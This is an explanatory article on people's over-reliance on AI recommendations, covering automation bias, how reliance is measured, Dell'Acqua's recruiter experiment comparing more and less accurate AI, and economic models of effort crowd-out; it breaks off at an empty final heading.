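# Over-reliance on AI recommendations, and whether a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions

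## What does it mean to rely too much on an AI recommendation?

Over-reliance on AI means accepting an AI recommendation that is wrong. The term comes from research on a common arrangement in which a computer system suggests an answer or action on a particular case and a person then decides. For example, a doctor might see a suggested diagnosis, a loan officer a forecast of default, or a recruiter a verdict on each applicant. Organisations keep a person in this role largely to catch the AI's mistakes, so the arrangement fails when the person accepts them. More accurate AI may not solve this problem. In a 2022 experiment, professional recruiters who had a less accurate system reportedly made better judgements than those who had a more accurate one. Interpreting such a result requires some agreement on what counts as relying too much and how to detect it.

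Two facts describe each decision once the truth comes out: whether the recommendation was right, and whether the person accepted it.

| | The person accepts it | The person overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The recommendation is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

An override is any decision that departs from the recommendation. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance is accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, which requires the ability to tell them apart. A person can avoid under-reliance by accepting every recommendation, or over-reliance by rejecting every one, without making that distinction.

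How well people can tell good AI advice from bad depends on the kind of mistakes the system makes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that if the errors have no recognisable pattern, the best policy is to always follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the AI. Judging each recommendation separately helps only when people can recognise some of the errors.

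The table also classifies decisions in hindsight. Suppose a system is right 95 times in 100 and nothing about today's case seems odd. Accepting its recommendation is sensible, but five times in a hundred the table will count doing so as over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects that the usual definition doesn't distinguish someone who followed bad advice when the odds were nearly even from someone who followed it when their own judgement was much more likely to be correct. The table also can't be applied when advice has no right answer to check against, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) says of advice on personal and moral questions.

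Reliance in this sense is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude. The two often go together, but a customer can distrust a bank adviser and still decide that taking the advice is the best option. Researchers who want to measure reliance therefore need to record what people do, not just ask them how much they trust the AI.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

By the 1990s, cockpit computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes, navigating and diagnosing faults, and aviation psychologists suspected that crews had come to rely on them instead of checking for themselves. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly scenarios that contained automation failures. They used "automation bias" for the errors people make when they treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".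 More loosely, the term means the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own checking.

Over-reliance produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite instruments that contradict it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it. Only commission errors fit the table above, because in an omission error the system makes no recommendation and the person assumes that nothing is wrong.

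*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They had to keep a marker on a moving target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could have caught every fault by glancing at the instruments. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

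When asked, the students in Skitka's study underestimated the machine's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Those who made more errors tended to believe more strongly that the aid improved accuracy, and to feel more strongly that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses both a heuristic account of the bias, in which people use the machine as a mental shortcut, and an overtrust account. The students' results fit the heuristic account better, though correlations among 39 people can't establish which account is right.

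Across the whole session, the aid helped more than it harmed. The aided group gave 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for the unaided group. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the gap between students with and without the aid should set off "alarm bells", and the gap was alarming on the faulty events.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Working in pairs made no difference to either kind of error. Telling students about the two errors beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors, which suggests that the two have partly separate causes. Omission errors have more to do with attention. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency, meaning slack monitoring of an automated system, arises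 when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as the moving target did in Skitka's experiment.

The term "automation bias" has since spread. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses it for the tendency to rely too much on AI systems of any kind. Separating the two terms is more useful, because automation bias is only one cause of over-reliance. For example, a novice who cannot spot a bad diagnosis will over-rely on the AI without ignoring any evidence.

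Algorithm aversion, by contrast, is the tendency to give an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves, which typically leads to under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) links it to seeing the system's advice as inferior, and distinguishes it from confidence in one's own ability, which can lead to the same rejections. Automation researchers have called relying too much "misuse" and relying too little "disuse" since 1997, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The same person can accept a wrong recommendation and later reject a right one, so these terms don't divide people into two types, and a measure of reliance has to capture both errors.

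### Measuring reliance

The easiest thing to count is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the recommendation. Eight of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review report it. But people often agree with an AI because they would have reached the same answer anyway. If a loan officer was already going to refuse an applicant and the system also recommends refusal, the match is not evidence that the system influenced the decision. The two-by-two table has a similar flaw. When the person and the AI independently make the same mistake, the case counts as over-reliance, even though the advice changed nothing.

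Switching is a sharper measure. The experimenter asks for a decision, shows the advice, asks again, and then looks only at cases where the first answer and the advice differed. Schemmer and colleagues compute two rates from these:

- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stuck with the right answer.

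Schemmer and colleagues tried this on 200 people, who each judged whether sixteen hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The reviews were chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict kept their own right answer 72% of the time when the AI disagreed, and switched to right advice 30% of the time. In other words, they mostly kept their own answers, switching on 28% of disagreements when the advice was wrong and 30% when it was right. The closeness of these rates casts doubt on Schemmer and colleagues' reading of the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. A second group, which also saw the words that had influenced the AI's verdict, switched on 31% of disagreements when the advice was wrong and 39% when it was right, a clearer but still small difference.

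*Raising the Stakes* (2025) used the same two rates and found the reverse pattern. Its participants mostly followed right advice, but they also mostly gave up their own right answers, with a trend towards giving up more of them when the stakes were higher. So people have no fixed tendency to over-rely or under-rely on AI. Participants who deliberated longer rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, so they were more independent but not necessarily better at telling right advice from wrong.

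Measuring reliance by whether people switch to the AI's answer has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that many real decision-makers see the recommendation together with the case, and that a person who has already committed to an answer may cling to it. Asking for a first answer also makes people think through the case themselves, which they might not have done if they had seen the advice first.

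Comparison with an unaided group avoids this. In Skitka's experiment, for example, some people got the advice and others did the same cases without it. The difference between the groups is the effect of having the advice, including omission errors and any drop in effort that begins before the person looks at the case. However, the comparison gives only averages, so it can't identify which decisions the advice changed. Whichever measure they use, these experiments seldom test people who do the job. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review tested novices.

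### Person, AI and team

Whether it is worth giving a person AI recommendations at all is a separate question. Answering it requires comparing the person's accuracy without advice, the accuracy of accepting every recommendation (AI-alone accuracy), and the person's accuracy when they see the advice (team accuracy). Complementarity means that team accuracy is higher than both of the others.

Researchers don't all use the word that way. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that the team beat the AI, while Schemmer and colleagues require it to beat the person working alone too. In Schemmer's experiment, participants given advice without explanations scored 55.5% alone and 53.9% with the advice, on reviews where the AI scored 50%. That result meets the looser requirement even though the advice did not improve participants' accuracy. In Skitka's experiment, the corresponding figures were 83.7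 for unaided students, 88 for the aid and 88.7 for the two together, so the aided students scored about what they would have if they had always followed the aid.

That result is fairly typical. Peh and colleagues summarise a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI do better on average than people alone, but often do worse than whichever of the two does better alone. Sometimes there was little to gain from combining them. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan, also on fake hotel reviews, and calculated that even an ideally rational decision-maker would have gained very little by consulting the human judgements, because the AI was so consistently better.

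### Two loan officers and a hundred cases

In an invented example, Ana and Ben each decide whether to grant the same 100 loan applications, with recommendations from an AI that is right on 80 of them. Each would get 75 right without the AI. Each accepts 80 of its recommendations and overrides 20.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right recommendation | 75 | 64 |
| Accepts a wrong one (over-reliance) | 5 | 16 |
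| Overrides a right one (under-reliance) | 5 | 16 |
| Overrides a wrong one | 15 | 4 |
| Agreement with the AI | 80 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 90 | 68 |

An auditor who looked only at how often Ana and Ben agree with the AI would see no difference between them, but Ana achieves complementarity and Ben would have done better without the AI. If an AI is 80% accurate and a person follows it in 80 of 100 cases, the person's final accuracy can be anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on which 20 cases they override. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the general formula, which gives a wider range of 40% to 100% when the AI is 70% accurate and the person follows it 70% of the time.

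When there are only two possible answers, the arithmetic reduces to one line:

team accuracy − AI-alone accuracy = overrides of wrong advice − overrides of right advice

with everything counted as a share of all cases. Ana gains 15 and loses 5, and finishes ten above the AI. Ben gains 4 and loses 16, and finishes twelve below it. (With more than two possible answers it is harder, since a person can reject a wrong recommendation and then choose another wrong answer.)

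Ben's overrides are no better than chance, since he rejects 20% of the right recommendations and 20% of the wrong ones. Ana rejects 6% of the right ones and 75% of the wrong ones. The share of errors a person catches means little without the share of correct output they reject. Peh and colleagues use signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for telling a signal from noise, to measure separately how well a person distinguishes errors from correct output and how ready the person is to intervene at all.

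Another person, Carla, accepts all 100 recommendations. She over-relies more than anyone else, in 20 cases compared with Ben's 16, but she makes 80 correct decisions compared with his 68. Urging her to be more sceptical would make her decisions worse if she became sceptical in the same way as Ben.

Guo and colleagues found something close to Ben's problem in real data. They divide the shortfall from ideal performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. They applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, and Bansal and colleagues had suspected that over-reliance was why explanations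 brought no improvement. But following the AI too often accounted for very little of the loss, nearly all of which came from accepting its answer on the wrong questions.

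## What happened when recruiters were given more and less accurate AI?

People may check an AI's recommendations less closely when the AI is more accurate. If a car nearly always steers itself correctly, the driver has little reason to keep watching the road, and may not be ready when the car makes a mistake. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) tested whether something similar happens to recruiters. The paper's formal model predicts that people will put in less effort when their AI is more accurate, and that this can harm their decisions more than the extra accuracy helps.

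Recruitment suits the question because many companies use algorithms to screen applicants but few leave the whole decision to them. One reason for this caution is that applicants may game the software, and some websites help them adjust their CVs to get past it.

The experiment grew out of doctoral work at Columbia University. *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) is a dissertation built on three experiments, and its third chapter covers how to keep people engaged when they work with AI. The recruiter study has since become well known, but *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a recent look back from the Harvard Business School (HBS) AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, still cites it as a working paper.

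### The job

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through an online freelancing platform. All had at least a year's experience in recruitment, and 89% were based in the United States. They charged an average of $40.25 an hour, with rates ranging from $5 to $100. The advertisement presented the work as an ordinary contract to help a consultancy choose whom to interview for a large client. A recruitment agency advised on the wording to make the job more credible.

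Each recruiter saw 44 applications for a software engineering post, one at a time, and decided whether to invite the candidate to an interview. They were told to judge only mathematical ability and could invite any number of candidates. The screen at first showed only the candidate's name and some buttons, each of which revealed one part of the application, such as education. This let the software record how much each recruiter looked up and how long they took.

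In real hiring, nobody finds out how the rejected candidates would have done, so it is hard to tell whether a recruiter judged well. Dell'Acqua avoided this problem by building the applications from the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which tested working-age people in 24 countries. The survey includes a maths test, so each "candidate" already had a score that the recruiters couldn't see.

The test draws on 56 questions about using mathematical information in adult life, only four of which have an educational setting, according to the OECD's *What the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) measures*. In the sample questions, people read a thermometer, interpret figures on births in the United States and do a calculation about wind power stations. "True maths ability" in this experiment therefore means practical numeracy, which is not quite what an employer would look for in a software engineer.

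The OECD also treats numeracy as a matter of degree, but the experiment needed a cutoff score to grade the recruiters' decisions. A decision counted as correct if the recruiter invited a candidate who scored above the cutoff or turned down one who scored below it.

### The four groups

Dell'Acqua assigned the recruiters at random to four groups of 45 or 46 people, balancing the groups on characteristics such as gender, race and hourly rate:

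- *Perfect predictions*: the recommendations came straight from the candidates' true scores.
- *The 85% AI*, which the paper calls "Good AI": its recommendations were right for about 85% of candidates.
- *The 75% AI*, or "Bad AI": its recommendations were right for about 75% of candidates.
- *No AI*: these recruiters judged every application on their own.

The two fallible AIs came from an earlier experiment on why algorithms make biased predictions. In *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), about 400 machine learning engineers wrote algorithms that used details on a job application to predict people's maths scores in the same survey. Most of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, and the rest were freelancers. For the recruiter study, Dell'Acqua used the algorithm with the smallest prediction error as the 85% AI and combined two from the middle of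 the ranking to make the 75% AI. The weaker AI was therefore one that a company might realistically have bought, rather than a good algorithm made worse on purpose.

Recruiters knew from their instructions how accurate their AI was. Those with the 85% AI read that it had been performing "very well" and that the "vast majority" of its recommendations, about 85%, were correct. Those with the 75% AI read that it had been performing "well" and that the "large majority", about 75%, were correct. Both groups also read that the mistakes were on close calls. The perfect-prediction group read that its AI was more than 99% accurate.

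### Practice, scoring and pay

Recruiters judged the 44 applications in three phases. All recruiters judged the first four without AI and learned after each one whether they had decided correctly, which let Dell'Acqua measure their initial skill. For the next eight, recruiters in the AI groups saw recommendations and again received feedback, so they could check the AI's stated accuracy and learn how best to use the AI. Recruiters received no feedback on the last 32, and the main results use only these.

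Recruiters received an hour's pay at their usual rate, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, about half the average hourly rate. Practice decisions did not count towards the bonus, and the bonus terms were the same in every group.

The main analysis covers 5,184 decisions by 162 recruiters. Dell'Acqua excluded another 19 recruiters who failed a simple attention check. The failures were spread evenly across the groups, and including these recruiters gives consistent results.

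The paper measures accuracy in two ways, both of which Dell'Acqua registered before contacting any recruiter. One is simply the share of correct yes/no decisions. The other also uses confidence. With each decision, recruiters said how sure they were, on five steps from "not confident at all" to "extremely confident", and the two answers together gave a score from 1 to 10. For a candidate who deserves an interview, the scoring works like this:

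| Decision | Confidence | Yes/no score | 10-point score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Extremely confident | 1 | 10 |
| Interview | Not confident at all | 1 | 6 |
| Reject | Not confident at all | 0 | 5 |
| Reject | Extremely confident | 0 | 1 |

For a candidate who should be turned down, the same scores apply with "interview" and "reject" swapped. On the 10-point scale, being sure raises the score for a right decision and lowers it for a wrong one, so two recruiters could make the same 32 decisions and get different averages. The difference between the 75% AI and the 85% AI is much clearer on this scale than in the decisions themselves.

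### Accuracy

Dell'Acqua compared each AI group with the group that had no AI, adjusting for the candidate being judged, how far through the task the recruiters were, and characteristics such as their education and hourly rate. In the table below, each AI group's figure is the average for recruiters without AI plus the estimated effect of the AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, interprets the accuracy results the same way.

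| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Average on the 10-point scale | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Across all three kinds of AI, recruiters with AI were correct 5.9 percentage points more often than recruiters without it. Most of that gain came from the perfect AI, which added 12.5 points. The 75% accurate AI added 3.1 points, and the 85% accurate AI added 2.1, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

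Recruiters with the less accurate AI made only one more correct decision per hundred. If the two AIs had the same effect, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about half the time. On the 10-point scale, the 75% AI raised the average by 0.29 and the 85% AI by 0.08. A gap at least that large would turn up by chance only about 5% or 6% of the time, depending on whether the analysis also adjusts for experience and initial accuracy. The claim that recruiters judged better with a less accurate AI is based on this second comparison.

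### Following and overriding

Recruiters followed the more accurate AIs more often, as expected if they had read the instructions. "Following" here means agreeing with the recommendation, whether or not it changed the recruiter's mind.

In the perfect-prediction group, the AI was always right, so recruiters were right whenever they followed it and wrong whenever they didn't. This is why both figures are about 85%. The recruiters had read that the AI was almost never wrong and had seen this in eight practice rounds, but they still overrode about 15% of its recommendations.

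We can also estimate which recommendations the other two groups overrode by applying the same arithmetic as for Ana and Ben to the published averages. This assumes that the two AIs were right on exactly 85% and 75% of the scored applications.

| Per 100 applications | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides in total | 47 | 26 |
| Overrides of wrong advice | 24 | 8 |
| Overrides of right advice | 23 | 18 |
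| Team accuracy minus AI-alone accuracy | about 0 | about −11 |

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI caught about half of its 15 mistakes but rejected 18 correct recommendations, so they were much less accurate than the AI alone. Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI matched its accuracy. On these figures, they rejected nearly all of its 25 wrong recommendations and almost a third of its correct ones. They caught a surprisingly high share of the mistakes for people who would have judged only about 72% of applications correctly on their own.

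Dell'Acqua then tried to establish whether following the AI more often itself lowered accuracy. Recruiters who followed the AI a lot may differ in ability from those who followed it a little, so the paper uses an instrumental variable, a technique that uses only the differences in behaviour that the random assignment produced. Recruiters with the 85% AI followed it on about 21 more applications per 100 than those with the 75% AI, and scored about 0.21 points lower on the 10-point scale. Dividing the fall in the score by the rise in following suggests that following the AI on one more application lowered the score for that application by about one point (the paper's estimate is 1.08). For yes/no decisions the estimated effect was also negative, but only about half the size of its standard error.

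This calculation is valid only if the choice of AI affects recruiters' accuracy solely through how often they follow it. That is a strong assumption here, because the two AIs also gave different recommendations, and one AI's recommendations were right more often.

### Time and effort

The groups differed most clearly in how long they spent on each application. Recruiters without AI took about 20 seconds, and those with the 75% accurate AI took about ten seconds longer. The difference falls to nine seconds after adjusting for experience and initial accuracy, but either way it is far too large to be due to chance.

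Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI made about half a click more per application than those with the 85% accurate AI, on a base of eight clicks, and the difference could easily be chance. They seem to have opened roughly the same parts of each application but spent longer thinking about them or weighing them against the recommendation.

Recruiters with the 85% AI were only 1.4 seconds faster than recruiters with no AI, a difference that could be chance, and they clicked about as often. Dell'Acqua takes the gap between the two AI groups as confirmation that recruiters with a better AI fall asleep at the wheel, but the gap arose mainly because recruiters with the 75% AI worked harder than usual. Effort crowd-out, the fall in a person's own checking when advice is available or looks reliable, appears in the comparison between the two AIs but barely in the comparison with unaided work.

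The paper also compares the first and second halves of the 32 scored applications. Recruiters with the 75% AI sped up, from 12.5 seconds longer than the unaided group in the first half to 7.8 seconds longer in the second. Their advantage in correct decisions held steady at just over three points, so working harder does not seem to have tired them enough to make them less accurate. Dell'Acqua suggests that they were learning to work more efficiently. The abstract makes the stronger claim that their performance improved over time. It did, but recruiters without AI also improved, from 70.9% accuracy in the first half to 73.8% in the second.

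### Experienced recruiters

After finishing the task, recruiters said whether they had considerable experience in recruitment, and whether they had used AI advice in recruitment before. Seventy-two per cent claimed considerable recruiting experience, and 30% had experience with AI advice. The effects of the three AIs on correct decisions, in percentage points, differed between these groups:

| | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect predictions |
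|---|---|---|---|
| Less recruiting experience | +0.4 | +2.5 | +16.8 |
| More recruiting experience | +3.1 | +1.0 | +10.9 |
| Less experience with AI advice | +1.9 | +2.3 | +14.3 |
| More experience with AI advice | +4.6 | +0.6 | +7.9 |

The more accurate AI helped more among less experienced recruiters, and the order reversed only among experienced ones. On the 10-point scale, though, the 75% AI helped more in all four rows, and its lead was larger among experienced recruiters. For people with considerable recruiting experience, the 75% AI added 0.29 points and the 85% AI added 0.06. For the rest, the gains were 0.12 and 0.07 respectively.

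Experience with AI advice made the biggest difference to the time recruiters spent. The 75% accurate AI added 16 seconds per application for recruiters who had used such advice before and seven seconds for those who hadn't.

Dell'Acqua concludes that experienced recruiters are more inclined to think for themselves. This helps when the AI is mediocre, because they have something to add, but it can only do harm when the predictions are perfect, since every override is then a mistake. Experienced recruiters did gain less from perfect predictions than the others did. The explanation fits the pattern well, but only 47 of the recruiters in the main analysis had experience with AI advice, or about a dozen in each of the four groups. Chance could easily produce most of the differences between the 75% and 85% columns in samples of that size.

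### What Dell'Acqua makes of it

Dell'Acqua interprets the results as showing that an AI's accuracy and its user's effort can be substitutes. When the advice is good enough, people make less effort and follow it, even when their own judgement would have improved on it. An organisation that wants the best decisions from a person and an AI together therefore can't choose the AI just by testing it without the person. The paper suggests this as one possible reason companies have seen smaller productivity gains from AI than its technical progress would lead them to expect.

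It also places the result among older findings that people can decide better with less information. When orchestras began holding auditions behind a screen, judges could no longer see whether a musician was a man or a woman, and their decisions became less biased. Similarly, employers who received almost identical CVs tended to reject those with African-American-sounding names, so hiding the names might improve their choices. Dell'Acqua describes such cases as coarsening, which for AI advice means showing a person a less detailed version of the AI's prediction. The parallel is loose, because a screen hides something that misleads the judges, whereas the 75% AI gave recruiters more wrong answers and helped, if it did, by making them work harder.

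The value of experts' own judgement depends on how good the AI is. If it can do the whole task, experienced staff who insist on using their own judgement may only slow things down, and Dell'Acqua calls them a "sluggish rearguard". But their judgement is valuable when the AI is imperfect. The paper suggests that highly skilled workers may gain the most from an AI adapted to keep them alert, even if this makes it somewhat less accurate, and that the case is weaker for less skilled workers because their attention adds less.

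Dell'Acqua recommends "custom AI" designed to keep people engaged wherever their attention can improve the outcome, rather than simply a worse AI, and adds that stronger financial incentives or more interesting tasks might have the same effect. The HBS AI Institute suggests measures such as displaying the AI's confidence, signalling uncertainty on borderline cases, and getting people to engage with a case before they see the recommendation. The experiment varied only which AI recruiters had and how the instructions described it, so it did not test any of these measures.

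In an interview for Dropbox's *What happens when AI joins your team?* (2025), Dell'Acqua applied the idea to people who copy and paste an AI's answers without checking them, and urged workers to "check, validate, push back". The recruiters' task was narrower, since they received one recommendation per candidate and answered yes or no.

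## How could a more accurate adviser lead to worse decisions?

Checking an AI's recommendation takes time and attention, and the more accurate the AI is, the less often checking changes the answer. Suppose a person can find the right answer to any case by checking it, and is willing to do up to ten checks to avoid one mistake. If the AI is right 85% of the time, it takes about seven checks on average to catch a mistake, so the person checks everything and makes no errors. If the AI is right 95% of the time, it takes 20 checks, so the person accepts every recommendation and the share of correct decisions falls from 100% to 95%.

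This is effort crowd-out, and it can happen even when nobody is lazy or trusts the AI too much. The person in the example knows exactly how accurate the AI is and makes a sensible choice. Double-counting is a different explanation. It applies to people who work as hard as ever but give too much weight to AI advice that repeats evidence they have already considered.

### A model of effort

A real AI is surer about some cases than others, so a person can save effort by checking only the doubtful ones. Dell'Acqua builds this into a model of a recruiter who hires or rejects one candidate at a time. Each candidate is either good or not, and the recruiter starts out thinking that a candidate is good with probability *p*. The AI gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. Its precision, *a*, determines how well the scores separate the two kinds of candidate:

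- Among good candidates, the probability density of the score is a·sᵃ⁻¹.
- Among the others, it is a·(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹.

When *a* = 1, every score is equally likely for good candidates and for the others, so the AI is useless. As *a* rises, good candidates' scores cluster closer to 1 and the others' closer to 0.

The recruiter uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how likely it is that a candidate with this score is good. This probability is the posterior:

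P(good | s) = p·sᵃ⁻¹ ÷ [p·sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − p)·(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹]

The recruiter can then go with the likelier answer or make an effort to check, at a cost *C* between 0 and ½. Checking always reveals the truth, and a correct decision is worth 1, so checking is worth 1 − *C*. Going with the likelier answer is worth the probability that it is right, so the recruiter checks only when the posterior lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

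A more precise AI moves posteriors towards 0 and 1, so more of them fall outside the range where the recruiter checks. The recruiter then accepts more verdicts without checking, although each of those verdicts is also more likely to be right. The paper's central theorem is that team accuracy is U-shaped in the AI's precision. Accuracy is perfect when the AI is useless, because the recruiter checks everything, and when the AI is perfect, but the team makes some mistakes at any precision in between.

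The table is a worked example with invented numbers, in which half the candidates are good (p = 0.5) and C = 0.1.

| Precision *a* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-alone accuracy | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Cases accepted without checking | 0% | 20% | 59% | 80% | 90% |
| Team accuracy | 100% | 99.0% | 98.4% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| Recruiter's payoff after effort | 0.900 | 0.910 | 0.944 | 0.969 | 0.984 |

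When a = 2, the posterior equals the score, and all scores are equally common. The recruiter checks every case with a posterior between 0.1 and 0.9 and accepts the AI's verdict on the other 20%. Those verdicts are wrong 5% of the time on average, which makes one mistake per hundred cases. When a = 3, the posterior reaches 0.1 at a score of ¼ and 0.9 at a score of ¾, so the recruiter accepts 59% of the verdicts. Only 2.6% of these are wrong, but the recruiter accepts so many more that the total rises to 1.6 mistakes per hundred cases.

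Team accuracy is lowest when the AI alone is about 86% accurate, and doesn't get back to 99.0% until the AI is nearly 95% accurate. An employer who replaced the 75% accurate AI with a more accurate one would get more mistakes unless the new AI was nearly 95% accurate.

### Who loses

The recruiter gains from every improvement in the AI. Moving from a = 2 to a = 3 means about 39 fewer checks and roughly half a mistake more per hundred cases, and the recruiter's payoff rises from 0.910 to 0.944. An employer who cares about accuracy and doesn't bear the effort of checking is worse off. People deciding for themselves, with their own money at stake, would count both accuracy and effort and would be right to want the better AI.

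*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes the same conflict in a simpler setting, where a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem unaided. The condition for accepting comes down to one line:

own accuracy − AI's accuracy ≤ cost of effort ÷ value of being right rather than wrong

If being right is worth $1 more to a person than being wrong, and they would pay 10 cents to avoid thinking the problem through, they will knowingly follow an AI that is up to ten percentage points less accurate than they are. Raising the stakes shrinks this gap, but it disappears only if they don't mind the effort at all.

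An employer could try to restore effort by paying for accuracy, but checking earns the bonus only when the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, a bonus of $1 per correct decision makes checking worth up to 20 cents a case. If it is wrong in only two, checking is worth up to two cents, and the employer would have to offer $10 to restore the original incentive. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that when pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of maintaining people's effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy. This result generalises what Bastani and Cachon called the "human–AI contracting paradox" in 2025.

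Most of these models take people's skill as given. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models how skill develops and finds that more AI assistance can then reduce productivity.

### Imperfect and partial checking

Dell'Acqua assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort always finds the right answer. Under this assumption, recruiters without AI are always right, so an employer who cared only about accuracy would do best with no AI unless a perfect one were available. But the real recruiters were right only 72% of the time without AI.

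Dell'Acqua acknowledges that perfect effort is a simplification, and says that with imperfect effort the curve would be J-shaped, with accuracy dipping and then rising above its starting point. The dip can be tiny, though. Suppose that checking finds the right answer 90% of the time and everything else in the worked example stays the same. Checking is now worth 0.8, so the recruiter checks only when the posterior lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Team accuracy is 90% without AI, 89.6% with a 65% accurate AI, 90.0% with the 75% accurate AI and 93.7% with the 87.5% accurate AI, so the better of the two original AIs now produces better decisions. Whether effort crowd-out makes a better AI harmful therefore depends heavily on how accurate people are when they try.

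The model also conflicts with two of the recruiters' results. In the model, people override the AI only after checking, and check only when they are more likely than the AI to be right, so the team is never less accurate than the AI alone. But recruiters with the 85% accurate AI were about 11 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. In the model, recruiters also work hardest without AI, but those with the 75% accurate AI spent longer on each application than those with no AI.

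The model also allows only a full check or none, and a full check takes the same effort whether the recruiter begins nearly certain or has no idea. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, instead model people who choose how thoroughly to check, with the effort depending on how much uncertainty the check removes. They prove that when there are only two possible truths, such as a candidate being above or below a cutoff, AI advice never lowers the average quality of decisions. This extends a 2024 result by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt to many more kinds of decision.

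The reason is that people in this model keep checking until they reach a certain level of confidence either way, and that level doesn't depend on how sure they were at the start. If the AI's advice leaves them short of it, they do the remaining checking and end up as sure as they would have been without the advice. If the advice takes them past it, they stop at once, surer than they would have been. In Dell'Acqua's model, by contrast, a slight change in the posterior can leave a recruiter 90% sure when they would otherwise have learned the truth. The U-shape seems to come from this sudden drop in certainty. Real checking probably falls somewhere between the two models, since a recruiter can skim an education section but has to either phone a referee or not.

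When there are three or more possible truths, better-informed people can make worse decisions even if checking is flexible. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a treatment would help the 10% of patients who are severely ill a lot, help another 30% a little, and harm the remaining 60%. Without AI, a doctor finds it worthwhile to run tests, which identify some of the patients in both groups that would benefit. An AI then identifies the severely ill patients perfectly. The doctor treats them and stops testing, because the treatment is twice as likely to harm as to help everyone else, and the possible benefit is too small to justify a test. The patients who would benefit a little now all go untreated, and the value of the treatment decisions falls by 17.6%. The doctor is still better off with the AI once the cost of the tests is counted.

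### When distrust helps

In Dell'Acqua's model, algorithm aversion makes decisions more accurate. A recruiter who underestimates the AI's precision treats its scores as weaker evidence and so checks more cases. Suppose that, in the original worked example, the AI is 87.5% accurate but the recruiter believes it is only 75% accurate. The recruiter then checks 73% of cases instead of 41%, and team accuracy rises from 98.4% to 99.9%. The recruiter's own payoff falls from 0.944 to 0.926, so the mistaken belief benefits the employer at the recruiter's expense.

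The proof assumes perfect checking, so that extra checking can never do harm. Dell'Acqua points out that this excludes the case in which the AI is more accurate than an overconfident person who gives it too little weight. If checking is right 90% of the time, the same mild underestimate still raises accuracy slightly, from 93.7% to 94.2%, but a recruiter who ignored the AI altogether would be right only 90% of the time. The theorem also assumes that people who distrust the AI look harder, but they can simply reject its advice, as some recruiters did even when the predictions were perfect.

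### Who should have the final say?

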